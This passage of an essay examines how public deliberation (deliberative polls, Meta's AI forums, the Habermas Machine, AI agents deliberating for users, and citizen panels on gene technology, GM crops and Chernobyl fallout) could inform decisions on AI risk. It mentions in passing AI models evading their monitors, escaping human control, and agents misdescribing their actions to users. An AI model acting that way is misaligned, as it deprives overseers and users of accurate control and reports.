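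If the delay would cause 100,000 deaths, only the specialists' estimate and the public's first answer favor the safeguard. The public's first answer, 2 percent, implies that the safeguard would save 160,000 lives, while its second, one in 30 million, implies less than one. Specialists could try to narrow the range by testing what can be tested, such as whether a model can evade its monitors. The developer could also ask people how much they would give up to avoid a small and disputed chance of extinction.

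## Deliberative polling: what people conclude after briefing and discussion

Few people have considered how much they would give up to avoid a small and disputed chance of extinction, so a survey would mostly collect first impressions. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed deliberative polling in 1988 for questions like this. It is meant to show what a whole population would think if everyone had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

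### How a deliberative poll works

The organizers first poll a random sample of the population, then invite the same people to an event, usually over a weekend. They send participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Before it goes out, an advisory committee with members from opposing sides checks it for balance. For the virology rule, the committee might include a vaccine researcher who wants detailed answers and a biosecurity specialist who wants refusals.

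At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator makes sure that everyone gets a chance to speak and that the group considers both sides. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and everyone hears the answers. The participants then privately retake the first poll and don't have to reach a consensus.

People may change their minds for other reasons, such as the news, so organizers sometimes also poll a control group that does not attend. They can then estimate

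effect of the event = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

Fishkin also describes a trilemma among three democratic goals: participation (as many people as possible take part), equality (everyone's view counts the same) and deliberation (people consider the issue carefully). Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how common methods each sacrifice one. A mass vote offers participation and equality but little deliberation. An online forum can have many participants and real discussion, but organized interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation but includes very few people. If organizers drew 500 people from the whole world, each person would have the same chance of selection, about one in 16 million.

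An AI survey of billions would maximize participation. It would treat people equally only if everyone could take part and the AI understood them all equally well. It would offer little deliberation, even if the AI raised other people's perspectives as Altman suggested, because respondents would hear every argument from one company's model and never question someone who disagreed with the model.

### What the AI forums asked

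Meta has run several deliberative polls with Fishkin's lab under the name Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third were interested in attending. Of the people interviewed, 1,545 took part in video discussions moderated by an automated platform, and another 1,108 formed the control group.

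In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The table combines results from the 2023 forum with figures that Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published for this one:

| Proposal supported by American participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% |
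| 2023: They should do so if the user is informed and can delete the history | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| 2023: Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| 2025: AI glasses should always be on and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| 2025: The wearer should control what they process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| 2025: There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
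| 2025: Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

Participants wanted to know what a product was doing and to control it, and most became surer of this during the event. But some of the changes are smaller than they look. Support for government rules on glasses rose by 7.3 percentage points while the share with no opinion fell by 7.4 points. Average support on a scale from 0 to 10 rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

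The 2023 control group shows how much people's views would have changed without the event. American participants' average support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on the same scale, but it also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, which leaves about 0.6 points attributable to the event. In Germany, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 points among participants and 0.50 in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

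Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 ratings and found significant effects on four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. About two of 36 would appear significant by chance, so there is little evidence that the weekend changed Americans' views on most of the proposals. Even so, an opinion that people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments deserves more weight than a first impression. The comparison is imperfect because 39 percent of the people invited to the event completed it, compared with 74 percent of the control group. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be easier to persuade about them.

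The 2025 forum also had a control group, but the lab's report compares participants and the control group only on their starting views. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the change in opinions about AI glasses came from the forum.

Meta also held a forum on AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, in October 2024. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part. They considered how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in every country, for example from 77.2 to 88.7 percent in Nigeria and from 62.7 to 63.8 percent in South Africa.

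The share of participants who were positive about AI rose in all ten national samples across the three forums. A company that sells AI has an interest in that result, and spending a weekend discussing a product's uses may make people like it more. But events outside the forums seem to matter more. Among Americans, the share fell from 49.8 percent before the 2023 forum to 38.2 percent before the 2025 one, and this drop was larger than the gain at either forum.

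Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a broader forum on AI agents in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that it ask about their culture rather than guess from their location or language.

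Requiring users to approve an agent's actions is sensible, but it protects them only if the agent describes those actions honestly. Participants can decide that they want the final say, but specialists then have to test whether the agent's descriptions are accurate.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The margin of error for the Colorado group is about 14 percentage points, so its results can reliably show only large majorities.

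Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider scope. The lab's invitation to a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, listed the lab's AI forums but did not yet include this one.

The topics the organizers list for these forums all concern product rules and consumer protection, not bioweapons, large-scale hacking or loss of control over AI. In the forum on agents, "high-risk" meant a medical or financial task that could go wrong for the user. The forums are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss how a chatbot should behave. Nuclear power is a better test of how the method copes with a danger that could kill many people.

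### South Korea's vote on two nuclear reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The reactors were almost 30 percent complete, and canceling them would have wasted a great deal of money. His government paused the work and set up an independent committee, chaired by a former Supreme Court judge, to run a deliberative poll on whether to finish them.

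The committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and, from those willing to take part, chose 500 who as a group matched the population in age, gender and opinion about the reactors. Participants had about a month to study a briefing book and online lectures, to which both sides had contributed. In October, 471 of them completed a three-day meeting, where they held group discussions and questioned experts from both sides.

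They learned a lot. On a quiz of eight questions about nuclear power, the average score rose from 2.8 at the start to 4.8 before the final meeting and 6.0 at the end. Opinions also became firmer:

| Opinion on the reactors | First poll | Before the final meeting | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |

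When the committee asked everyone to choose a side, 59.5 percent voted to resume and 40.5 percent to stop. Among those with an opinion in the first poll, 57 percent had already wanted to resume, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed, although many people described the result as a dramatic shift toward nuclear power. Some individuals may have switched in each direction, but mainly, undecided people made up their minds and divided in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

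Most participants wanted to finish these two reactors, but 53.2 percent also wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power over time, and many asked for stricter safety standards. The government followed the first two recommendations within days. It resumed construction, canceled plans for other new reactors and decided not to extend the lives of old ones. The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed the phase-out after taking office in 2022, less than five years later.

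Participants heard experts argue about accidents and earthquakes, and nearly all said that safety mattered to their choice, but they did not have to decide whether the reactors were technically safe. The national regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, had approved the construction permit in 2016, and the operator still needed a separate license to run the reactors. The vote could stop a reactor the regulator had approved but could not overrule a rejection. This arrangement is useful for dangerous technology because a mistaken public can cancel a safe project but can't put an unsafe one into operation.

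The regulator's work was also flawed. In 2019, a Seoul court found the construction permit unlawful, partly because two commissioners had been ineligible to vote on it, but let the permit stand because revoking it would have harmed the public interest. Public deliberation had not uncovered that problem, but opponents of the reactors found it and took it to court.

A similar vote on an AI model would be harder. Reactors have decades of operating records, and one of the same design was already running at the same site, so a participant who asked how often such plants fail could get an answer based partly on experience. Asking how often a more capable AI would escape human control would bring expert guesses that differ enormously. The Korean participants could also count on an independent regulator to check the reactors before startup, whereas AI developers still make most decisions about whether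 their own models are safe to release.

### How much trust the results deserve

People usually learn something from deliberative polls, but mostly what the briefing covers. At the forum on AI glasses, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51.2 to 78.7 percent. The share who knew what hallucinations are (false statements a model presents as true) rose from 38.4 to 55.0 percent. But the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 percent. So few people got that question right that it may have been confusing, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also concludes that the event did not necessarily improve people's understanding of how AI works.

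This matters little for deciding whether glasses should record strangers, but it would matter a lot if the same people had to judge whether a safety test was convincing, because they would need to know how a model can pass and still be dangerous. The Koreans' larger gains suggest that a month of study helps more than a weekend, although the two quizzes may not have been equally difficult.

Groups of people who already agree tend to become more extreme when they talk, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the law of group polarization. Deliberative polls seem to avoid this fairly well by mixing people at random and giving them both sides' arguments. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. They found that groups did not routinely or strongly polarize, and did not generally adopt the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin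 has a stake in his method's success, so independent replications would be valuable.

The evidence on lasting effects is thinner. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research by Fishkin's team suggesting that deliberation can durably reduce hostility between political opponents. The team brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019, and a year later the participants voted differently from a control group. The researchers attributed this to greater interest in politics. The effect is real, but it does not show that participants kept the same views on each issue. Opinions about AI could also become outdated even if people don't change their minds. Participants in the 2023 forum, for example, gave considered answers about chatbots that could not yet do a day's work on their own.

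Whoever chooses the questions strongly influences the conclusions. Meta asked how agents should provide personalized experiences, which assumes that they should. Participants in such a forum can ask for more privacy, but they have no obvious way to say they don't want the product. An agenda for catastrophic risk would need to include the options a developer would like least, such as delaying a model or never releasing it.

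Participants also depend on the experts who brief them. A committee preparing a briefing on extinction would have to decide whose estimates to include and whether to write them as percentages or as "1 in X", and either choice could change what participants conclude. Presenting two sides equally can mislead people when nearly all the evidence favors one. If every expert has missed a danger, even a balanced briefing will omit it, and 500 participants are unlikely to bring it up however long they discuss the subject.

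It is less clear how much the discussion adds to the briefing. In a 2003 study of a small citizens' jury in Australia, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that people changed their minds more while hearing the evidence than during the discussion that followed. If that is generally true, an AI that briefed people one at a time could provide much of the benefit. The briefing would still have to be fair, and there would be no opponents in the room to object if it wasn't.

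### The Habermas Machine and the limit on scale

Enríquez and colleagues note that deliberative polls need careful sampling, trained facilitators, a venue and payments to participants, and that these costs limit even well-funded polls to a few hundred people. Stanford's platform already moderates video discussions without human staff, so the company or government running a poll can add groups fairly cheaply.

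Expert answers are harder to provide at scale. If eight billion people met in groups of ten and each group sent in one question, the experts would receive 800 million questions. A panel might answer 40 in a weekend. An AI would have to answer the rest or merge them into a few common ones, and merging could lose the most valuable question, which could easily be one that only a single group thought of.

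The best-known attempt to automate the discussion itself is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. In small groups of up to five, people wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then looked for a statement that the group could support:

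1. One language model wrote many candidate statements based on everyone's opinions.
2. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the group saw the leading statements.
4. Participants ranked these statements and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements about 56 percent of the time. That advantage is modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight.

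These results are impressive for questions of value, where a statement that everyone can accept may be what a group needs, but they provide much less evidence about questions of fact. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the Habermas Machine, explain that it was designed to combine opinions fairly without evaluating their substance. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a laboratory procedure was harmless, the system would help them write a clear statement of that belief. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI that supplies reliable information, but warn that it could lead people to predetermined conclusions.

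Participants also can't easily tell whether the AI has represented them fairly. The second model may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of some people, such as those who don't write in standard English, which would effectively give them a weaker vote. Anybody can compare the final statement with five written opinions, but with 1,000, a person could hardly tell whether the AI had left out an argument or invented one. Tessler and colleagues also expect that a system rewarded for approval in very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

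One proposal is to divide the work into levels. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check the statements at every level. Eight billion people would need ten levels, and a minority view could disappear along the way. If 40 percent of people hold a view, the tables have nine people each, and each table passes on only its majority's opinion, the view would win at about 27 percent of tables at the first level, 6 percent at the second and 0.01 percent at the third. The Habermas Machine is designed to include dissenting opinions, so it should do better than this, but nobody has shown that it would over ten levels.

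Written discussion can avoid the need for small groups. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) argues that discussion can grow to tens of thousands of users only on platforms where people post ideas and react to them whenever they have time. But no participant can read everything, so an algorithm has to choose which ideas each person sees, which gives it much the same power as the chair of a meeting. If it shows a warning about a dangerous model to only 50 of 50,000 participants, the warning may never gain support, however good it is. Grossi points out that researchers studying online democracy have paid very little attention to how these algorithms should work.

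Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments communicated only through the AI. This can make them more honest, because nobody is watching their reactions, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it gives them little chance to develop trust and empathy. Someone who has met a person with a weak immune system may think differently about the risk of an epidemic than someone who has only read a summary of that person's opinion.

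Enríquez and colleagues favor using AI to translate, summarize and moderate while people do the thinking and deciding. They argue that understanding other perspectives takes time, and that speeding it up would lose the change in preferences that makes deliberation valuable. This seems right, but it means AI can reduce the cost of organizing a deliberation much more than the time each participant must spend on it.

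### When AI agents deliberate for people

Some researchers have also tried to save participants' time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their views and joins discussions for them. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank one another's proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has done. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, often without their users knowing at the time.

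The agents sounded too much alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means two texts match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The most likely explanation is that the language model filled gaps in what the agents knew about their users with its own views. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual.

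AI-simulated respondents can also make people seem too different. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers seem nearly universal. A company using them could overestimate or underestimate disagreement, and it would have to survey real people to find out which.

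Users rarely checked what their agents had said. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the website's own system, only eight had ever revised an opinion, even though the website emailed them weekly about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. The problem gets worse as agents become more active, because a correction changes only an agent's future opinions, not those already submitted.

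Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing the joint statements and also found that the statements that best represented the agents tended to be vague. The website's method ranked first for representation, but two AI judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A statement that AI should be safe and beneficial could win a vote among billions of agents, but it wouldn't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

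The most serious objection is that the agents deliberate while their users' views stay the same. A deliberative poll is useful because people may think differently after hearing the other side, but an agent working from an old interview has only its user's earlier views to go on. If it predicts that the user would change their mind, nobody can check the prediction unless the user goes through the same process. Researchers could test such predictions by running an ordinary deliberative poll, giving each participant's agent the same briefing and discussions, and comparing the agents' final answers with the participants'. For a question such as how much risk of an epidemic to accept, the answers of people who were undecided at the start would be the most informative, since more than a third of the Koreans began undecided.

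## Participatory technology assessment: what citizen panels contributed to past decisions

In participatory technology assessment, small, organized panels of citizens judge a technology's aims, risks and governance to inform decisions. Governments began using these panels in the 1980s, decades before Altman suggested that an AI could consult everyone. The panels usually write their own recommendations, unlike deliberative polls, which measure how a random sample's opinions change. If ordinary people can spot dangers that specialists overlook, the panels' records are a good place to look for examples.

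### The Danish consensus conference

Technology assessment began as a job for specialists. The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies, and closed the office in 1995. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century* counts 18 European agencies that began similar work in the meantime.

The consensus conference also started with experts. The US National Institutes of Health introduced it in 1977 as a meeting where medical specialists tried to agree about treatments. As Hendriks (2005) explains, the Danes adapted it by putting ordinary citizens on the panel and making the experts witnesses.

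The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference* describes how citizen panels were chosen and prepared. For each conference, the Board, which advised the Danish parliament, invited about 1,000 randomly selected adults. It chose 14 of those who wanted to take part, selecting people who differed in age, gender, education, occupation and home region. The panel received background material and spent two weekends preparing, when they wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts.

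The conference lasted three days and was open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions, which could concern biology, law, money or ethics. The panel questioned them further the next morning, then spent the rest of the day and much of the evening writing a report that all its members could accept. On the third day, it presented the report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's opinions. Members of parliament then received the report.

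The rule about corrections lets experts correct a panel's facts but not its value judgments. This could make things difficult for a panel that was right about a fact when all the experts were wrong. The Board mostly avoided such cases by choosing subjects on which public attitudes were unclear. In 1992, for example, a panel accepted the genetic engineering of animals to develop a cancer treatment but rejected it for creating new pets. The panel was judging the purposes of the two uses, which might be equally safe.

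### Denmark's 1987 conference on gene technology

The first consensus conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Levidow (2007) reports in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* that the Board timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate. The panel wrote about both risks and ethics. It had a direct effect that few citizen panels have matched since, because Parliament accepted one of its main recommendations and excluded animals from the national gene technology research program for 1987 to 1990.

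The conference also contributed to a wider debate. Between 1987 and 1990, the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Trade unions produced teaching materials on questions such as whether genetically modified (GM) crops would ease or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas. Levidow argues that this debate forced Danish regulators to consider how GM crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole, while the dominant EU countries assumed that the crops would benefit the environment. Danish officials then pressed for the same broader assessment at the European level.

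This is a good example of the public improving a risk assessment by broadening the question. Specialists still had to work out how much herbicide farmers would use and how it would affect wildlife. But it is hard to tell how much the 14 citizens contributed, because environmental groups had started the debate before the conference and received public money to continue it.

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament and polled the public to study the conferences' effects. He concluded that participation helps decision-makers assess a technology but does not replace their own assessment.

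### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, Britain held a large public debate, called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Malcolm Grant, who chaired its steering board, says in Open University's *GM* that the organizers wanted the government to commit to listening and taking what it heard into account. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. The Independent reported 675 public meetings and 36,557 feedback forms, and described the result as overwhelming opposition.

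A team of independent researchers who followed the debate from behind the scenes called it an important experiment but found that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). After the debate, they had the polling company MORI interview 1,363 people in their homes, using quotas to match the British population. Of these people, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent were undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

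The debate collected about 27 times as many responses as the survey but gave a worse estimate of public opinion, because people who cared enough to fill in a form were unusually likely to be opponents. But it identified the public's concerns fairly well. The survey also found widespread worry about risks, and Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 79 percent wanted organizations separate from government to regulate GM food. The debate's official aim, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to inform the government about the "nature and spectrum" of public views. An open invitation can reveal the range of views without showing how many people hold each one.

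The most important technical evidence came from large field trials rather than the debate or the survey. Since 1999, scientists had been comparing GM and conventional crops across Britain. They reported in October 2003 that fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape supported less wildlife than conventional ones, mainly because of the weedkillers farmers used with them, while fields of GM maize supported more. The people who filled in the forms had no way of knowing that maize would differ from beet. In March 2004, the government followed the trial results crop by crop, opposing the growing of the beet and the rape but approving the maize with conditions. The company that had developed the maize withdrew it within weeks.

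### The 2008 forum on human enhancement

The US National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in March 2008, asked 74 people what society should do about technologies that might one day improve healthy people's memory, strength or senses. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe how they adapted the Danish method to a much larger country. The participants met at six universities for two weekends, at the start and end of the month. In between, participants from all six sites joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. The group at each site then wrote its own report.

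All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access. Three groups worried about terrorists or unexpected military uses, and three wanted a right to refuse enhancement.

Participants answered the same questions before and after the forum. The share with no opinion on whether the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 55 to 3 percent. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6 to 28 percent, and the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23 to 46 percent. Among those with an opinion, the proportion who saw greater risks rose from 13 to 29 percent. Yet on another question, the share who were at least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks fell from 82 to 66 percent. The group's apparent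 optimism differs so much between the two questions that neither result is strong evidence on its own.

Most of the technologies did not exist, so the participants could not inspect them. Their 61-page briefing included fictional scenes that scientists had checked for plausibility, including one about a brain chip that delivers information while its owner sleeps. People can usefully decide whether they would want such a chip and who should pay for it, but they can't discover its side effects from a story.

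Hamlett and colleagues, who evaluated their own forum, were too generous in presenting it as a truly national assessment. They recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, and 41 percent of participants called themselves liberal, compared with 25 percent of Americans, while only 14 percent were conservative, compared with 36 percent of Americans. The forum had 74 participants, so a change of 15 percentage points means that about 11 people gave a different answer.

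*The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, points out that the forum also had no formal link to any decision-maker. The participants seem to have noticed this, because by the end they felt more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect politics.

### NASA's asteroid forums

NASA had a specific decision to make in November 2014, when it worked with ECAST, a network of universities, policy groups and science museums, on forums about its asteroid plans. CSPO's *Informing NASA’s Asteroid Initiative* reports more than 250 participants across daylong meetings in Phoenix and Boston and a weeklong online forum. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* mentions only 100 participants, in the two cities.

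One question was whether NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission should capture a small asteroid whole or pick up a boulder from a larger one. NASA would then bring it into orbit around the Moon for study. According to ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), participants preferred the boulder by a wide margin. After balancing cost, schedule and risk, they also favored sending people to orbit Mars before attempting a landing.

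NASA's managers saw preliminary results from the forums before choosing the boulder option in early 2015, so the forums may have influenced the choice. But NASA also had engineering reasons, including the technologies it expected to develop for later missions. To measure the forums' effect, NASA would have had to record its managers' preferences before they saw the results. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who helped organize the forums, including Farooque and Kessler (2023), who write in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that the outcome surprised everyone. The government canceled the mission in 2017.

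The forum worked with technical options that engineers had already designed. Participants could weigh an extra year of delay against a greater chance of success, but someone else had to estimate the delay and the chance.

### What the panels added

The four cases contributed mostly values and priorities:

| Case | Values and priorities | Neglected questions | Practical knowledge | Technical risk estimates |
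|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1987 | Keep animals out of the state research program | Ethics and, through the wider debate, effects on farming as a whole | None reported | None reported |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Caution about commercial growing | Who profits, and which regulators deserve trust | None reported | None; field trials supplied them |
| US forum, 2008 | Treat disease before enhancing healthy people | A right to refuse enhancement | None reported | None reported |
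| NASA, 2014 | Retrieve a boulder; orbit Mars before landing | None reported | None reported | None; engineers supplied them |

The column of neglected questions may overstate what the panels contributed. For instance, researchers wrote the briefing for the 2008 forum, so participants may have taken some of their questions from it.

None of the accounts of the four cases describes a panel finding a technical hazard that specialists had missed. This is unsurprising, since the panels learned about each technology mainly from specialists and did no tests of their own. Four cases can't show that panels never do this, and organizers may not have recorded every useful remark. Still, these cases give little reason to expect a survey to uncover hidden dangers in an AI model.

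### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known example of lay people correcting experts involved sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, rather than a panel. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills there. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes what he learned from long interviews with the farmers.

On 20 June, the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks seemed long enough. Lamb from the hills had contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000. Lambs excrete caesium quickly enough to halve the level about every 12 days. If they ate clean grass, the level after t days would therefore be

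1,500 × 0.5^(t/12)

On clean grass, the caesium level in the sheep would have fallen below the limit in about a week and to about 450 in three weeks, but the new grass was contaminated. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium remained available to plants, and the sheep kept eating it. The restrictions initially covered more than 9,000 British farms, and the last ended only in June 2012.

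The farmers were right about several practical matters. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but there was so little valley grass that it would, in one farmer's words, "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had predicted.

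But scientists, not the farmers, discovered the mistake about the soil over the next two years, as they tried to explain why contamination remained high. Some ecologists told Wynne and his colleagues that they had known about the problem and had informed the government, but that its advisers thought too much like physicists to listen. If so, the government could have avoided its worst error by consulting a wider range of specialists.

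Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated the same area. Scientists confidently blamed Chernobyl because of the ratio of two caesium isotopes. It later emerged that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The farmers could not have measured this themselves, but they distrusted the official explanation because of the secrecy about the fire and the failed predictions about the ban.

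Cooperation later improved, with farmers helping to monitor their sheep and discussing the results with scientists. In 2010 and 2011, specialists estimated that even the most exposed consumers would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year if the restrictions ended, well below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. The government lifted the restrictions after discussing these findings with the farmers and holding a public consultation.

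The farmers were not typical members of the public. Collins and Evans re-examined the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of a theory that recognizes expertise gained through experience. A random panel of 14 British people would have had about a one in 400 chance of including even one farmer from the restricted farms (counting one farmer per farm). A survey of everyone would have reached all the farmers, but it would have revealed what they knew only if it included a question about sheep and fences. Going to the farms and asking would have been much easier. Officials who dismissed the farmers in person might also have overlooked a few thousand comments in a database.

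Residents sometimes notice a hazard before officials do. In Woburn, Massachusetts, in the 1970s, Anne Anderson, whose son had leukemia, learned of other cases nearby and suspected the town's water. Officials did not test it when she asked. In 1979, after someone found abandoned barrels of chemicals in the area, the state tested two wells, found industrial solvents and closed them. Health officials later confirmed that the town had unusually many childhood leukemia cases. It took chemical tests to establish that the water was contaminated, and linking the solvents to the illness was harder still. Anderson's report needed checking however few people shared her suspicion, as does a pharmacist's report that a chatbot got a dose wrong.

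### A citizens' panel at the AI Safety Summit

Citizen panels have also begun to consider AI. In November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, chosen by lottery to reflect a diverse population, spent several days attending public events around the summit and questioning experts.

The panel asked for a global body to govern AI, with seats for citizens and independent scientists as well as governments and companies. It also wanted training for people whose work AI would change, and a continuing national conversation that included the public. These recommendations resemble the American assembly's ranking of AI risks from the same year, in which oversight came above any particular danger.

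The panel did not propose a capability threshold or estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and its requests may stay relevant longer as a result. AI models have improved so much since 2023 that a technical judgment from that time would be out of date, but the request for independent scientists to help oversee the companies makes at least as much sense now. Someone would still have to decide what those scientists should test and what result should stop a release.

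### Criticisms and replies

Most panels are too small to show what share of a country holds an opinion. Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, also doubts that public meetings are the right way to involve people in science policy. Practitioners reply that panels only advise, and that hearing from 14 informed citizens is better than hearing from none. A panel of that size can often pick up common concerns. If 20 percent of the population has a certain concern, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 14 randomly selected people will share it. For a concern that only 1 percent have, the chance is 13 percent, so the panel would probably miss it.

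This calculation assumes that everyone selected takes part. In practice, people volunteer, and volunteers for two weekends on gene technology probably have more free time and interest in the subject than their neighbors. The Danes reduced this problem by inviting people at random and then choosing a varied group. The American organizers paid each participant $500, but neither measure brings in people who distrust the exercise.

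Sponsors can also influence the result by deciding what the panel may discuss. Levidow describes a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops in the early 1990s, funded by a ministry that was promoting biotechnology. About 50 people took part, including critics from environmental groups. The critics wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organizers limited the discussion to the crops' own consequences. Critics had to prove risks, but approval did not depend on supporters proving benefits. The environmental groups withdrew before the end, complaining about the work of commenting on long expert reports. One of their experts said that giving people so much paper could destroy participation.

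The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that groups who present their position as scientific must accept scientific judgment on factual questions. He was right that claims about gene flow or toxicity need evidence. But evidence about a new crop alone cannot settle whether to compare it with other methods of weed control, because that is a choice about which question to ask. Meta's question about how AI agents should personalize their services had a similar limit.

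Organizers can limit the sponsor's control. In the Danish method, the panel writes its own questions and helps choose the witnesses. The American organizers had an outside committee review their briefing for balance. These safeguards help, but someone still chooses the overall subject. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares conferences on electricity and GM food and finds that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organizers first framed the issue.

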